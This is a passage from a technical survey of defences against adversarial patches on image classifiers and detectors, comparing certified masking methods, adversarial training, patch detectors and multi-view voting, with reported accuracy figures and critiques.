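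In the worst case, every mask but one gives a dissenting label and the second round requires hundreds of predictions. Xiang and colleagues describe a version called challenger masking that needs fewer. It applies two masks with different labels together, treating one as the current candidate and the other as the challenger. If the resulting label matches the challenger's, the challenger becomes the candidate. Otherwise, the challenger is eliminated. This continues until only one label is left. On an image with two-mask correctness, a mask that covers the patch is never eliminated, because every pair of masks gives the true label. Each comparison eliminates one mask, so 36 masks need at most 71 predictions. The certified accuracy is the same, but clean accuracy is slightly lower because a wrong dissenting label has to pass fewer tests.

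*PatchCURE* (2023) reduces computation by applying double masking to intermediate features as well as to images. Masking the image means running the whole network again for every mask, but if the defender masks the output of an early layer instead, only the layers after it have to run again. The layers before the mask need small receptive fields, since otherwise the patch would affect features that the mask leaves visible. Masking at a later layer saves more computation, but more of the network then has to work from small regions, which lowers accuracy just as it does in voting over fragments.

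In tests by Zhou and colleagues, *PatchCURE* reached 81.4% clean and 53.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet against 32-pixel patches, which cover 2% of the image. Both are below PatchCleanser's 83.9% and 62.1%. The figures come from separate experiments with differently built transformers, so the gap only roughly indicates how much accuracy PatchCURE loses by saving computation.

### CertMask's single round

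Lyu and colleagues try to avoid the second round. Their defence, CertMask, arranges the masks so that $k$ of them cover any allowed patch, where $k$ is 6 in the main experiments. It classifies the image once with each mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that label. If they disagree and one label appears exactly $k$ times, it returns that one. Otherwise it returns the most common label. The classifier should give the true label for all $k$ copies in which a mask covers the patch, so a label with exactly $k$ votes is probably the true one. CertMask's reported certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 2% patch is 75.5%, which is 13.4 points above PatchCleanser's.

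The rule does not guarantee the right label. For the 2% patch, the masks are 48 pixels wide and the formula gives a grid of 42 by 28, or 1,176 masks. If six masks cover the patch, the attacker may influence the other 1,170 votes. An attacker who gives one wrong label exactly six votes and spreads the rest over other labels ties that label with the right one at $k = 6$ votes, and the rule does not specify which to return.

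An easier option for the attacker is to let the true label have more than six votes. For example, a classifier might label a certain photograph "dog" however much of it is hidden, unless one particular pixel is visible and bright red, when it answers "cat". The attacker changes only that pixel, which the threat model allows because the attacker doesn't have to use the whole patch area. Each pixel lies under 54 of the 1,176 masks, so the vote is 54 for "dog" and 1,122 for "cat". Neither label has exactly six votes, so CertMask returns the most common one, "cat".

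On the clean photograph, this classifier gives the right answer under every mask and every pair of masks, so PatchCleanser would certify the photograph. After the attack, it would return "dog", because the classifier still answers "dog" whichever second mask is added. Real networks are more complicated, and an attacker may find it hard to control so many answers, but a certificate must hold for every allowed patch, including those nobody knows how to make.

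The paper's four theorems, proved in the appendix, concern geometry and not the classifier's answers or the voting rule. The first gives the condition for a mask to cover a patch. The second and third give lower bounds on the number of masks needed to cover every possible patch position, once or $k$ times. The fourth shows that one way of placing the masks uses at most twice the minimum number. The theorems also concern coverage by at least $k$ masks, whereas the voting rule depends on exactly $k$. Lyu and colleagues define certified accuracy as the share of images that their certification procedure verifies, but they do not write out the procedure.

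The coverage result supports a weaker guarantee. If the classifier is right under every mask on the clean image, at least six answers stay right whatever the patch does, so a wrong label can never be unanimous. A system that raised an alarm at every disagreement would catch the attack. CertMask's reported accuracies look more like those of this alarm-only certificate. When Xiang and colleagues ran Minority Reports on ImageNet with PatchCleanser's masks, its alarm-only certificate reached up to 74.3%, close to CertMask's 75.5%. In CertMask's own tests with a 3% patch, reducing $k$ from 6 to 1 raised certified accuracy from 74.0% to 78.6%. That would make sense if each extra mask only added another chance of a wrong answer on the clean image, but it would be odd if the vote became more robust with repeated coverage.

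It is also doubtful that CertMask saves computation. Lyu and colleagues compare growth rates, and say that computation grows in proportion to the number of masks for CertMask and to its square for PatchCleanser. But CertMask uses 1,176 masks where PatchCleanser uses 36, so it always makes more predictions than PatchCleanser's worst case of 666. Challenger masking's computation already grew linearly, with a proof.

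### What a certificate promises

CertMask's figures show why it matters whether a certificate guarantees the right label or only an alarm. To certify an alarm, the classifier must be right under each mask on its own, while PatchCleanser certifies recovery of the label only if the classifier is right under every pair of masks. An alarm-only method can therefore certify more images without being a better defence. Zhou and colleagues class two of their earlier methods as alarm methods. CrossCert (2024) compares the outputs of different label-recovering defences to detect an attack, and HiCert (2026) uses masks to guarantee detection.

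Both kinds of certificate usually apply to clean test images. In use, the system receives an image that may already have a patch on it, without the true label. A defender could still run PatchCleanser's check by using the classifier's answer on the unmasked image in place of the true label. Zhou and colleagues prove that this check fails whenever the clean image has a certificate and the patch has changed the classifier's answer. The mask that covers the patch restores the original answer, which contradicts the answer on the unmasked image. PatchCleanser still returns the right label, but the check cannot confirm that the label is right.

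MRCert, Zhou and colleagues' 2026 defence, can issue a certificate for such an image. It first tests whether the classifier gives the same answer under every pair of masks as it does on the unmasked image. If so, it returns that answer. If not, it looks for a mask under which the answer stays the same when any two more masks are added, and returns that answer. If it finds none, it treats the image as having two patches and looks for a suitable pair of masks.

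For an image that reaches the second test, the certificate requires one more mask. There must be a mask $i$ for which the answer $c$ stays the same when any three further masks are added. Suppose somebody changes another patch-sized region, and mask $a$ covers it. Every copy masked with both $i$ and $a$ still gets the answer $c$. Each of MRCert's tests compares a set of copies that includes at least one of these, so the changed image is labeled $c$ whichever test it passes.

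MRCert can therefore guarantee that changing any one patch-sized region of the image it receives would not change its answer. Restoring the original pixels under the attacker's patch is one such change, so the answer for the attacked image must match the answer for the clean one, even though MRCert does not have access to the clean image. This holds only if the received image is clean or has one patch within the size limit. The certificate also doesn't show that the answer for the clean image was right, so a classifier that labels a clean image of a wolf as "dog" can still receive a certificate for "dog".

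Zhou and colleagues tested which clean images would keep both the right label and a certificate after any allowed patch. A clean image qualifies if the classifier labels it correctly under every combination of four masks. PatchCleanser has the same requirement for two patches. The table gives their results on ImageNet. The voting method is a version of smoothing from the CrossCert work.

| Method | Patch width | Clean | Certified | Right and certified after any patch |
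|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 16 pixels | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| *PatchCURE* | 16 pixels | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| MRCert | 16 pixels | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| Voting | 32 pixels | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| *PatchCURE* | 32 pixels | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| MRCert | 32 pixels | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

Another test used attacks on 500 images. Among the patched images that fooled the undefended classifier, MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1% with 16-pixel patches and 24.8% with 32-pixel patches. *PatchCURE* certified none of them, but over all the images with 32-pixel patches, it gave the right label for 62.2%, compared with 49.0% for MRCert. MRCert is therefore useful mainly where a system can act on the certificate, for example by slowing a vehicle down when a prediction has no certificate.

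### Training a classifier to see past the masks

The proof works for any classifier, but the number of images it certifies depends on how well the classifier classifies images with missing regions. McCoyd and colleagues found their defence extremely ineffective unless they had trained the network on images with random squares hidden. That training lowered accuracy on complete images by at most 0.3 points.

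Xiang and colleagues saw the same effect with Cutout, a method that hides random squares in the training images. It helped their transformer only a little on ImageNet, raising certified accuracy from 59.4% to 62.1%. On photographs of house numbers, it raised a ResNet's certified accuracy from 0.9% to 65.3%, while clean accuracy hardly changed. A single mask can hide much of a digit, and a network that wasn't trained on such images can't be expected to classify them well.

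*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* improves on this with Greedy Cutout, another way of training on partly hidden images. Lyu and colleagues quote 82.4% clean and 64.9% certified accuracy for it on ImageNet with a 2% patch. PatchCleanser's proof still applies, because the new training doesn't change the masks or the two-round procedure.

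Saxena and colleagues showed that traffic signs are an especially hard case, because a pair of digits in the middle of the sign distinguishes one speed limit from another. They trained a small convolutional network in the normal way and measured its errors under each of the 36 masks. The error rate was about 3% with masks at the border, but 50% to 59% with the four over the centre. With the digits hidden, signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit images in the test set, and only 1.7% of all the signs.

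Their remedy, mask-aware training, hides two regions of every training image with masks from the defence's set. The first mask comes from the central 4 by 4 part of the grid half the time, and from anywhere otherwise. The network therefore trains on the same kind of image it is given during certification.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy with the defence | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
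| Small network, normal | 93.8% | 1.7% |
| Small network, mask-aware | 93.2% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-50, normal | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 93.7% | 60.0% |

Saxena and colleagues tested 2,000 of the 12,630 available images and trained each network once. Sampling error on 2,000 images is about two percentage points, far too small to explain gains of more than 50 points. With only one training run, we can't tell how much the exact figures would vary, so the difference between 53.5% and 60.0% is less certain than the benefit of the training. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the network learns to rely on cues away from the centre, but they did not test which cues. If some come from the background of the photographs, the gain may be smaller on roads that look different.

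The results under attack are weaker evidence than the certificates, because the patches targeted the undefended network. Saxena and colleagues also tried only one random location per image, and they added the patches digitally instead of photographing printed stickers. Without a defence, the normally trained ResNet-50 classified 76.6% of the attacked signs correctly. Adding PatchCleanser lowered this to 74.6%, because the masks caused more errors than they prevented. With mask-aware training, PatchCleanser raised accuracy from 80.7% to 85.7%.

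## Learning what attacks look like

PatchCleanser makes no use of what a patch looks like, so with 36 masks it has to run the classifier at least 36 times per image. But Xu, Xiao and colleagues observe in *PatchZero* that patches tend to be highly textured, with patterns and colours unlike those of natural images. A neural network can learn these features from examples. The defender can then find the patch, or train the classifier to disregard it, without knowing its exact size or hiding parts of unattacked images.

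Learning what attacks look like saves a lot of time, but the defender gives up the certificate. On one graphics card, an undefended ResNet-50 classified the 50,000 ImageNet validation images in 8 minutes. Xu and colleagues needed 12 minutes with their learned defence and 758 minutes with PatchCleanser.

### Training the classifier on patches

In adversarial training, the defender attacks the network during training and teaches it to answer correctly anyway. In the notation of the patch formula, the defender looks for weights $w$ that solve

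$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{m,\,p}\; L\big(f_w((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p),\, y\big)\Big]$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the position $m$ and pattern $p$ that raise the loss most for a given image, and in the outer minimum, the defender tries to make that worst loss small on average. In practice, the computer alternates between optimising a patch for each image in a batch against the current weights and taking one training step on the patched images. A few dozen gradient steps rarely find the worst possible patch, so the loss can be low at the end of training even if the classifier is still vulnerable to patches that the search missed.

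Researchers first used this method against small perturbations spread over the whole image. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) found that training against such perturbations gives little protection against patches. They proposed Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA), which trains on a simple stand-in for physical attacks. The attacker places one rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image and fills it with an optimised pattern. Optimising a pattern for every position would take too long, so the search first slides a plain grey rectangle across the image and keeps the position where it raises the loss most. Gradient steps then optimise the pattern there. A faster version uses the gradient of the loss to pick 10 or 30 promising positions and tries the grey rectangle only at those.

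The table shows the accuracy of networks that recognise ten people's faces, against a patch designed to make them predict one particular wrong identity. The rectangles in DOA's training covered 10% of the image.

| Patch area | No defence | Training on small perturbations | DOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 99.3% | 94.2% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 80.7% | 48.3% | 98.7% |
| 10% | 41.2% | 34.4% | 97.8% |
| 15% | 19.4% | 28.9% | 97.2% |
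| 20% | 9.8% | 23.5% | 81.2% |
| 25% | 5.8% | 19.0% | 24.2% |

DOA works against patches 1.5 times as large as those it was trained on, but fails against patches 2.5 times as large. The defender therefore needs to know the patch's size, but only roughly.

DOA can also help when the attack's shape differs from the one used in training. Wu and colleagues simulated an attack that puts several small stickers on a stop sign. After 1,000 optimisation steps, an undefended network recognised 25% of the 40 attacked stop signs, and one trained on small perturbations recognised 42.5%. A network trained with DOA on single squares recognised 90.5%, but accuracy on unattacked signs of all kinds fell from 98.7% to 92.5%. When DOA used the faster search, accuracy was 95.8% on unattacked signs and 84% on the attacked stop signs.

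### Moving the patch during training

*Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) optimises the patch's position together with its pattern. After each gradient step, the attack tries moving the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and makes the move that raises the loss most, if any does. A version that needs less computation tries only one random direction. Half of each training batch consists of clean images, to protect clean accuracy. The patches measured 8 by 8 pixels in 32 by 32 images, or 6.25% of the area, and had to stay out of the central 10 by 10 pixels so that they would not hide the object.

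The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. The attack optimises the patch's pattern and position, and an image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly in all 33 attempts.

| Patches used in training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Signs, clean | Signs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 1.2% |
| Random pixels, random position | 90.9% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 20.1% |
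| Optimised, fixed position | 89.9% | 14.9% | 97.9% | 6.1% |
| Optimised, random position | 90.9% | 36.7% | 97.9% | 83.6% |
| Optimised, one move tried per step | 91.3% | 37.2% | 97.6% | 89.6% |
| Optimised, four moves tried per step | 91.2% | 54.9% | 97.3% | 89.4% |

Training on squares of random pixels did almost nothing to prepare the CIFAR-10 network for attacks. Training on images with hidden squares helps PatchCleanser because its masks remove the attacker's pattern before the network classifies the image, but a network that processes the pattern needs to be trained on optimised patterns. The position of the patches during training also matters. The network trained with patches in one fixed place classified 97.0% of signs correctly when the attacker used that place, but only 14.4% when the attacker chose places at random.

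The table overstates the benefit of moving the patch, because trying four moves at each step takes five times as many runs of the network. When Rao and colleagues kept the position random and doubled the gradient steps from 25 to 50, accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images rose to 64.3%, compared with 54.9% from trying four moves, and training took less than half the computation. On traffic signs, moving the patch still gave higher accuracy for the same computation, 89.6% against 80.0%.

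Adversarial training puts the defence in the network's weights, so an ordinary white-box attack targets the whole defended system. The measured accuracy depends on how long the attacker searches. The CIFAR-10 network trained with patches at random positions correctly classified 81.9% of the images under an attack with 100 gradient steps, and 42.8% under one with 1,000 steps.

Rao and colleagues saw no loss of clean accuracy, and suggest that patched images are so different from clean ones that learning to classify patched images does not interfere with classifying clean ones. But DOA did lower clean accuracy on signs, and Xu and colleagues found a larger loss on RESISC-45, a set of aerial and satellite photographs, where adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 92.9% to 83.9%.

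### Finding the patch and removing it

A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and clean the image first. Early defences of this kind used fixed rules. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) relies on the observation that patches concentrate fine, high-frequency detail in one place. It measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ, finds the regions where large differences cluster, and smooths those regions.

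Another early defence, by Jamie Hayes, borrows from methods for removing digital watermarks. According to Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) in *IPG*, it locates the patch with a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel influences the label, and then fills in the region from its surroundings. Karmon and colleagues had found that the patch does not always stand out in such a map. A defence that smooths areas of fine detail will also smooth grass or a brick wall.

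*Segment and Complete* (2021) replaces fixed rules with a trained network. It protects object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object in an image, rather than classifiers. The network marks every pixel it classifies as part of a patch, and a second step completes the marked area to a regular shape in case the network missed some pixels. This second step provably removes the whole patch if the network's marking differs from the true one by at most a certain number of pixels. The proof does not guarantee that the network will be that accurate, so it is not a certificate like PatchCleanser's. The defence did not reduce performance on clean images, and it also worked on patch shapes and attack methods it had not been trained on.

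PatchZero applies nearly the same idea to classifiers. Its patch detector assigns each pixel a probability of being unaltered. PatchZero replaces every pixel below 50% with the dataset's average colour, extends the replaced area by a few pixels to cover the patch's edge, and passes the result to the classifier.

Xu and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with patches covering 2% of the image, optimised in three ways. Masked PGD follows the gradient in steps of fixed size. Masked AutoPGD adjusts the step size as it goes, and in this test it could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Masked Carlini-Wagner produces subtler patterns.

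| Defence | Clean | Masked PGD | Masked AutoPGD | Masked Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 14.4% | 9.4% | 49.6% |
| PatchGuard | 60.4% | 49.4% | 48.9% | 57.0% |
| PatchCleanser | 80.5% | 64.3% | 63.6% | 73.1% |
| PatchZero | 81.5% | 75.6% | 76.8% | 74.2% |
| Removal with the true location known | 81.6% | 81.4% | 81.3% | 81.4% |

The last row shows that losing 2% of the pixels barely lowers the classifier's accuracy, so most of the five to seven points that PatchZero loses under attack are due to patches it failed to remove completely. PatchZero trained on patches from the two PGD attacks, while PatchCleanser did not train on any patches. PatchZero's accuracy is more than 11 points higher than PatchCleanser's against those two attacks, but only one point higher against the Carlini-Wagner attack. All these patches targeted only the classifier, and accuracy is lower when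 the attacker also targets the patch detector.

Xu and colleagues also measured how well the detector transfers between attacks. Trained on Masked AutoPGD alone, PatchZero classified 81.1% of images correctly under that attack and 67.0% under Carlini-Wagner. Trained on Carlini-Wagner, it reached 77.4% under that attack and nearly 81% under each of the other two. They think this is probably because a detector that has learned to find subtle patches also finds conspicuous ones. This suggests that a defender should train on patches that are hard to see, even if they are less effective as attacks.

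PatchZero also works with object detectors. On the PASCAL VOC dataset, a patch reduced a detector's average precision, a standard score for finding and labelling objects, from 49.2% to 6.5%, and PatchZero restored it to 41.5%. A version trained on square patches also removed diamond-shaped and octagonal ones. Its failures included a patch whose texture resembled the background.

### Moving the suspect to another image

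Patches share more than texture. Brown and colleagues designed their toaster sticker to work in any scene, and *Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) uses this property to detect such universal patches. A universal patch usually changes the label when pasted into the corner of another photograph, whereas a real toaster cut out of a photograph seldom does. The defence has four steps.

1. Compute a saliency map, average neighbouring values so that isolated peaks disappear, and draw a box around the highest point. The box covers about 20% of the image.
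2. Paste the contents of the box into two clean images that the attacker has not seen, at the place that matters least to their labels.
3. If both images now get the same label as the original, suspect a patch. Otherwise, return the original label.
4. Erase the contents of the box, use a generative network to fill the gap with plausible content based on the surrounding pixels, and classify the image again. If the label changes, return the new one. If it stays the same, dismiss the alarm.

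The last step catches false alarms. When the box contains a whole chihuahua, pasting it into a picture of a bird may well produce the label "chihuahua". Erasing only part of the box preserves some of the dog, so the repaired picture is more likely to keep its label, in which case the system dismisses the alarm. Erasing less also leaves more of a real patch in place, so the defender has to trade fewer false alarms against more missed attacks.

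Chen and colleagues tested patches covering 5% to 7% of the image on four datasets. The first three steps detected 96% of attacks on average, with false alarms on 3.3% of clean images. Erasing and refilling the whole box reduced false alarms to 0.7%. On ImageNet, the full defence returned the right label for 77.5% of attacked images, compared with 53.9% for *Local Gradients Smoothing*, which had a false-positive rate of 12.1%.

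Filling in the gap helps most when the missing part is important. On photographs of celebrities, it raised accuracy under attack from 48.1% with a blank box to 64.6%, but on ImageNet it added only about two points. These percentages appear to cover only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, because the accuracy under attack on ImageNet, 77.5%, exceeds the network's clean accuracy of 74.2%. They are therefore not comparable with PatchZero's.

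The transplant test assumes that the attacker wants a patch that works in more than one scene. Somebody who only wants to change the label of one sign, seen from one road, does not need such a patch. The single-image patches of Karmon and colleagues stopped working when shifted by one pixel, and a patch like that would probably pass the test as harmless. Chen and colleagues exclude such attacks from their threat model.

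### What each piece of knowledge is worth

*Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (Zhao and Stamm, 2021) measures how much a defender gains from knowing more about one attack. Zhao and Stamm bought six road signs and attacked each with black and white stickers, computing a separate layout for each of 15 wrong labels. This gave 90 photographs of attacked signs. The classifier, trained to distinguish 17 kinds of US road sign, had labelled all the photographs of the unattacked signs correctly, but it misclassified all 90 of these.

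Photographing the signs matters because researchers disagree about how well digital simulations test a defence. Wu and colleagues treat a simulated sticker as a harder test than a printed one, since the simulated attacker needn't cope with changing viewpoints. Zhao and Stamm found that defences behave very differently on photographs, where curved surfaces, blur and sensor noise alter the stickers. They warn that a defence tuned to perfect digital patterns may fail on real ones.

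The defense depends on how much the defender knows about the attack. With full knowledge, the defender knows whether a sign has been attacked and where the stickers are. With partial knowledge, the defender knows only which attack algorithm to expect. To predict where the stickers would go, the defender treats the classifier's current answer as the attacker's target and runs the attack from other possible true labels to that target. The defender first tries the labels with the next-highest classifier scores. With no knowledge, the defender fills in randomly chosen blocks in 100 copies of the image and combines the classifier's answers.

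| What the defender knows | What the defender does | Attacked signs corrected | Accuracy lost on clean signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker positions and colours | Swaps black and white in the stickers | 92.2% | 0 |
| Sticker positions | Fills in the stickers from their surroundings | 67.8% | 0 |
| Attack algorithm | Fills in three predicted layouts | 70.0% | 0 |
| Nothing | Fills in random blocks in 100 copies | 41.0% | 0.2 points |

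Knowing the algorithm raised the share of corrected signs from 41% to 70%. Knowing the stickers' positions as well did not raise it further when the defender filled in the stickers, partly because the computed layouts did not line up exactly with the real ones. Also using the colours raised it to 92%, because turning black stickers white and white ones black ruins the pattern even if the alignment is slightly off.

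Two details of the experiment make defenders with partial or no knowledge look more effective than they would be in practice. The defender with partial knowledge predicted layouts only for the six signs Zhao and Stamm had bought, not for all the signs the classifier can recognize. For the defender with no knowledge, they tried many block sizes and numbers of blocks and reported the best combination. Filling in 75% of each copy instead of 62.5%, for example, corrected more attacked signs (47%) but lowered accuracy on clean ones by 25 points.

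The study also shows that defences can fail when the defender is wrong about what attacks look like. Hayes's watermarking defence corrected 22.2% of the attacked signs, and local smoothing corrected none. Both look for the features of a typical adversarial patch, but plain black and white stickers have little texture and do not always draw the classifier's attention. On one sign, the stickers shifted the classifier's attention away from the sign altogether, so removing the most influential region would have left the stickers in place.

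### Attempts to manage with less knowledge

More recent work tries to keep the speed of learned defences while assuming less about the patch. One approach is to study the classifier instead of the attack. *Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the classifier's internal activity on clean images of each class into recurring components, called concepts, which might correspond to a wheel or a patch of fur. It then ranks the concepts by how much they affect the prediction. For a new image, the defence takes the two most important concepts for the predicted class and blurs the 5% of pixels where each is most active. It assumes that a patch can only change the label by strongly activating something the classifier relies on.

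On ImageNette, the defence restored the right label for 94.4%, 96.0% and 95.9% of successfully attacked images with patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the image. PatchCleanser scored 92.2%, 91.2% and 90.3%, and its accuracy on clean images was one percentage point lower. But Mehrotra and colleagues had reduced its masks from six to three. If these are the numbers per side, the mask formula gives a width of 96 pixels instead of 64 for a 2% patch on a 224-pixel image. Each mask would then hide more than twice the area, which would put PatchCleanser at a disadvantage in the comparison.

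The method does not take the patch's size as an input, but the share of pixels to blur plays a similar role. When Mehrotra and colleagues blurred 2% of pixels per concept instead of 5%, accuracy against patches covering 3% of the image fell from 95.9% to 52.1%. They did not test patches designed to manipulate the concepts, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

A different approach is to train on more varied patches, but these take a long time to make. For a YOLO object detector, Lee and colleagues needed 49 hours to optimise one patch in the usual way, which uses all the images in every round. Their method, incremental patch generation, optimises a patch on a small random sample of images, saves it, and then continues optimising it on a new sample. It produced 25 patches in 113 hours. These were slightly weaker on average, hiding 60.0% of objects from the detector, compared with 66.9%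 for the conventional patch.

Lee and colleagues then trained the detector on 50 such patches. The attack success rate of those patches fell from 62.1% to 16.2%, with almost no loss on clean images. When they generated new patches against the retrained detector, the success rate was 58.8%, only about three points below the original rate. They describe this as a significant improvement in robustness, but the detector seems mostly to have learned to recognise the 50 patches it had seen. Even the result on familiar patches may be too favourable. The detector's average precision was 0.755 on images with those patches but only 0.468 on the ordinary clean test, possibly because the patched images had been part of its training.

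Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, studied this gap for the simpler task of deciding whether an image contains a patch. They added ten patches to photographs from ImageNet and from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. A pretrained network turned each image into a list of features, and a simple statistical classifier learned to separate patched images from clean ones. When the same patch appeared in training and testing, the best combination of network and classifier reached 99.3% accuracy on COCO and 99.0% on ImageNet. When they trained on one patch and tested on the other nine, the best average accuracy was 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet. Adding camera-like noise to the test images lowered accuracy by another five to six percentage points.

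VGG16, a convolutional network, was the best feature extractor for detecting familiar patches, but a vision transformer did better on new ones, so a defender who compares systems only on known patches may pick the wrong one. With the transformer, accuracy on unseen patches in COCO photographs ranged from 73% to 86%, depending on which patch was used for training.

Training on a single patch severely handicaps a detector, and one trained on nine might recognise the tenth more reliably. But all ten patches came from one existing collection and had been optimised against the same three networks. A patch from a different algorithm could look less familiar to the detector than any of them. Kumar and Agarwal also list DIFFender (2023), which locates patches with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, but they did not include it in these tests.

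## Combining glimpses and video frames

A car driving up to a stop sign may photograph it hundreds of times. An adversarial patch on the sign may fool the classifier in some frames but not in others. A system that already receives many views of an object can check them against each other, without knowing what patches look like or controlling the camera. The same approach can work on a single photograph if the system examines several regions of it in turn, much as a person's eyes do.

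### Glimpses of one image

The human eye sees sharply only around the point it is looking at, a property called foveation, and it jumps from one point to another. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, based a defence on foveation. Their system crops the image to a selected region and resizes that region to the size the network expects.

The attack in their experiments was faint noise over the whole image, not a patch. For each photograph they computed approximately the smallest noise that removed the correct label from the network's five best guesses. Their explanation of why cropping helps is that, close to a photograph of an object it recognises, a network behaves almost like a linear function with some weights $w$. If $T$ is the crop and $\varepsilon$ the noise, the score for the correct label is roughly

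$$w^\top T(x) + w^\top T(\varepsilon)$$

Cropping moves and enlarges the object, which hardly changes the first term because the network has trained on objects of many sizes in many positions. The same crop shrinks the second term because the noise works only on the exact pixels for which the attacker computed it.

On clean ImageNet photographs, the five best guesses of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, included the correct label 78.4% of the time. The noise lowered this to 0.5%, and cropping to a box that a person had drawn around the object raised it to 78.0%. Accuracy was 70.8% with three crops around the most eye-catching parts of the image, which a system could find by itself.

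These recoveries look better than they are, because the noise was only just strong enough to change the classifier's answer, so any weakening could undo the change. When Luo and colleagues used noise of the same strength for every image, cropping raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points as long as the noise was nearly invisible. They also computed noise for one known crop, which reduced AlexNet's accuracy to 1.8%, and shifting the crop restored it to 76.8%. This result assumes that the attacker prepares for only one crop, but EOT, published two years later, lets an attacker prepare for many at once.

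Later work imitated the eye more closely. In *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, Shah and Raj (2023) keep the whole image but increasingly blur it and reduce its colour with distance from the point of focus. A model of human gaze selects five points of focus. They tested the system on images altered by white-box attacks, which again added faint noise, and on images with common, non-adversarial corruptions. Its accuracy on these images was 12 to 25 percentage points higher than an ordinary network's.

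### Where the benefit of glimpses comes from

*On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy, 2024) tested two existing recognition systems that were not designed as defences. GFNet first classifies a shrunken copy of the whole image, then processes three small crops at full resolution. One part of the network chooses each crop, and another combines information from all the glimpses. FALcon starts from a grid of points, and wherever it detects part of an object, it widens its view until it encloses the object. It then classifies the region in which it is most confident. Both systems are "active" only in that they choose which parts of an existing image to process.

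The attack was black-box because the attacker computed the noise against ResNet-34 and then used it on the other networks. The noise could change each pixel by at most 8/255, about 3% of the full range. Under one standard attack, an ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 31.5% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, FALcon 49.8% and GFNet 57.8%. Without an attack, all three had accuracies between 73% and 76%.

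Much of this benefit seems to come from shrinking the image, which blurs fine noise. When Mukherjee and colleagues shrank the attacked images to 96 by 96 pixels, the ordinary ResNet-50 classified 46.0% correctly, only 6.4 points below its 52.4% accuracy on clean images of that size. When the attacker computed the noise on the small images instead, GFNet's accuracy fell to 34.4%.

Looking from several points contributed less. When Mukherjee and colleagues counted FALcon as correct if any of the regions it found gave the right label, not just the most confident one, its accuracy rose from 49.8% to 53.8%. Even a perfect rule for choosing between FALcon's glimpses would therefore have added only four percentage points.

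*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) shows how misleading such results can be when the attack doesn't take the defence into account. The defence, inspired by the eye's tiny involuntary movements, stacks four copies of a CIFAR image at different resolutions, each with random noise and a random shift, and trains one network to classify them all at once. It then combines guesses from several of the network's layers with a rule that limits the influence of any single overconfident guess. The paper reports 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a standard set of noise attacks.

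Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the publicly released version and measured 62% accuracy under the same attacks. The random changes and the combining rule had made the gradients useless to an attacker without making the network much more robust. To compute the noise, they replaced the combining rule with a plain average and averaged the gradients over many random changes. When they applied this noise to the original system, its accuracy fell to 11%. They list "aggregating multiple viewpoints" among the past ideas that did not work against such noise.

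### Why noise results do not carry over to patches

All the glimpse experiments above used faint noise over the whole image. Mukherjee and colleagues illustrate their argument with a picture of an adversarial sticker, but even the Patchwise-IFGSM attack they used has the same limit of 8/255 per pixel. None of these studies measured how well glimpses resist a patch whose pixels the attacker can choose freely.

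Brown and colleagues warned in 2017 that defences built for small changes might fail against large ones, and the explanations for the glimpse results support this warning. Luo and colleagues' linear approximation holds only for small changes to the image. Their argument also requires an attack that stops working when it is moved or resized, but an attacker who uses EOT trains the patch to keep working after those changes. Shrinking the image smears fine noise, but a patch covering 2% of the image still covers 2% afterwards.

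A crop that leaves out a patch can still defeat it, as a mask would. But a crop around a stop sign will include a sticker in the middle of the sign. GFNet and FALcon also choose regions that look important for recognising an object, and a patch like the toaster sticker is meant to look more important than anything else in the scene. Such a patch might therefore attract their glimpses, though Mukherjee and colleagues did not test this.

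### Voting over video frames

The evidence for video is more direct. *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) filmed real signs with stickers on them and tried to detect the attack from many frames. Its detector, VisionGuard\*, raises an alarm but does not recover the right label.

VisionGuard\* builds on VisionGuard, a detector for single images. VisionGuard brightens the image, runs the classifier on both versions, and measures the difference between the two sets of label probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the difference exceeds a threshold, VisionGuard classifies the image as attacked, on the assumption that brightening changes the label probabilities more for a sign with adversarial stickers than for an unaltered one. VisionGuard\* repeats this for the most recent frames and raises an alarm if at least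 half of them are classified as attacked.

Kaur and colleagues worked out when the vote is certain to be better than a single frame. Suppose VisionGuard judges each frame correctly with probability $p > 0.5$, and that its errors in different frames are independent. Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, then bounds the chance that a vote over $L$ frames is wrong:

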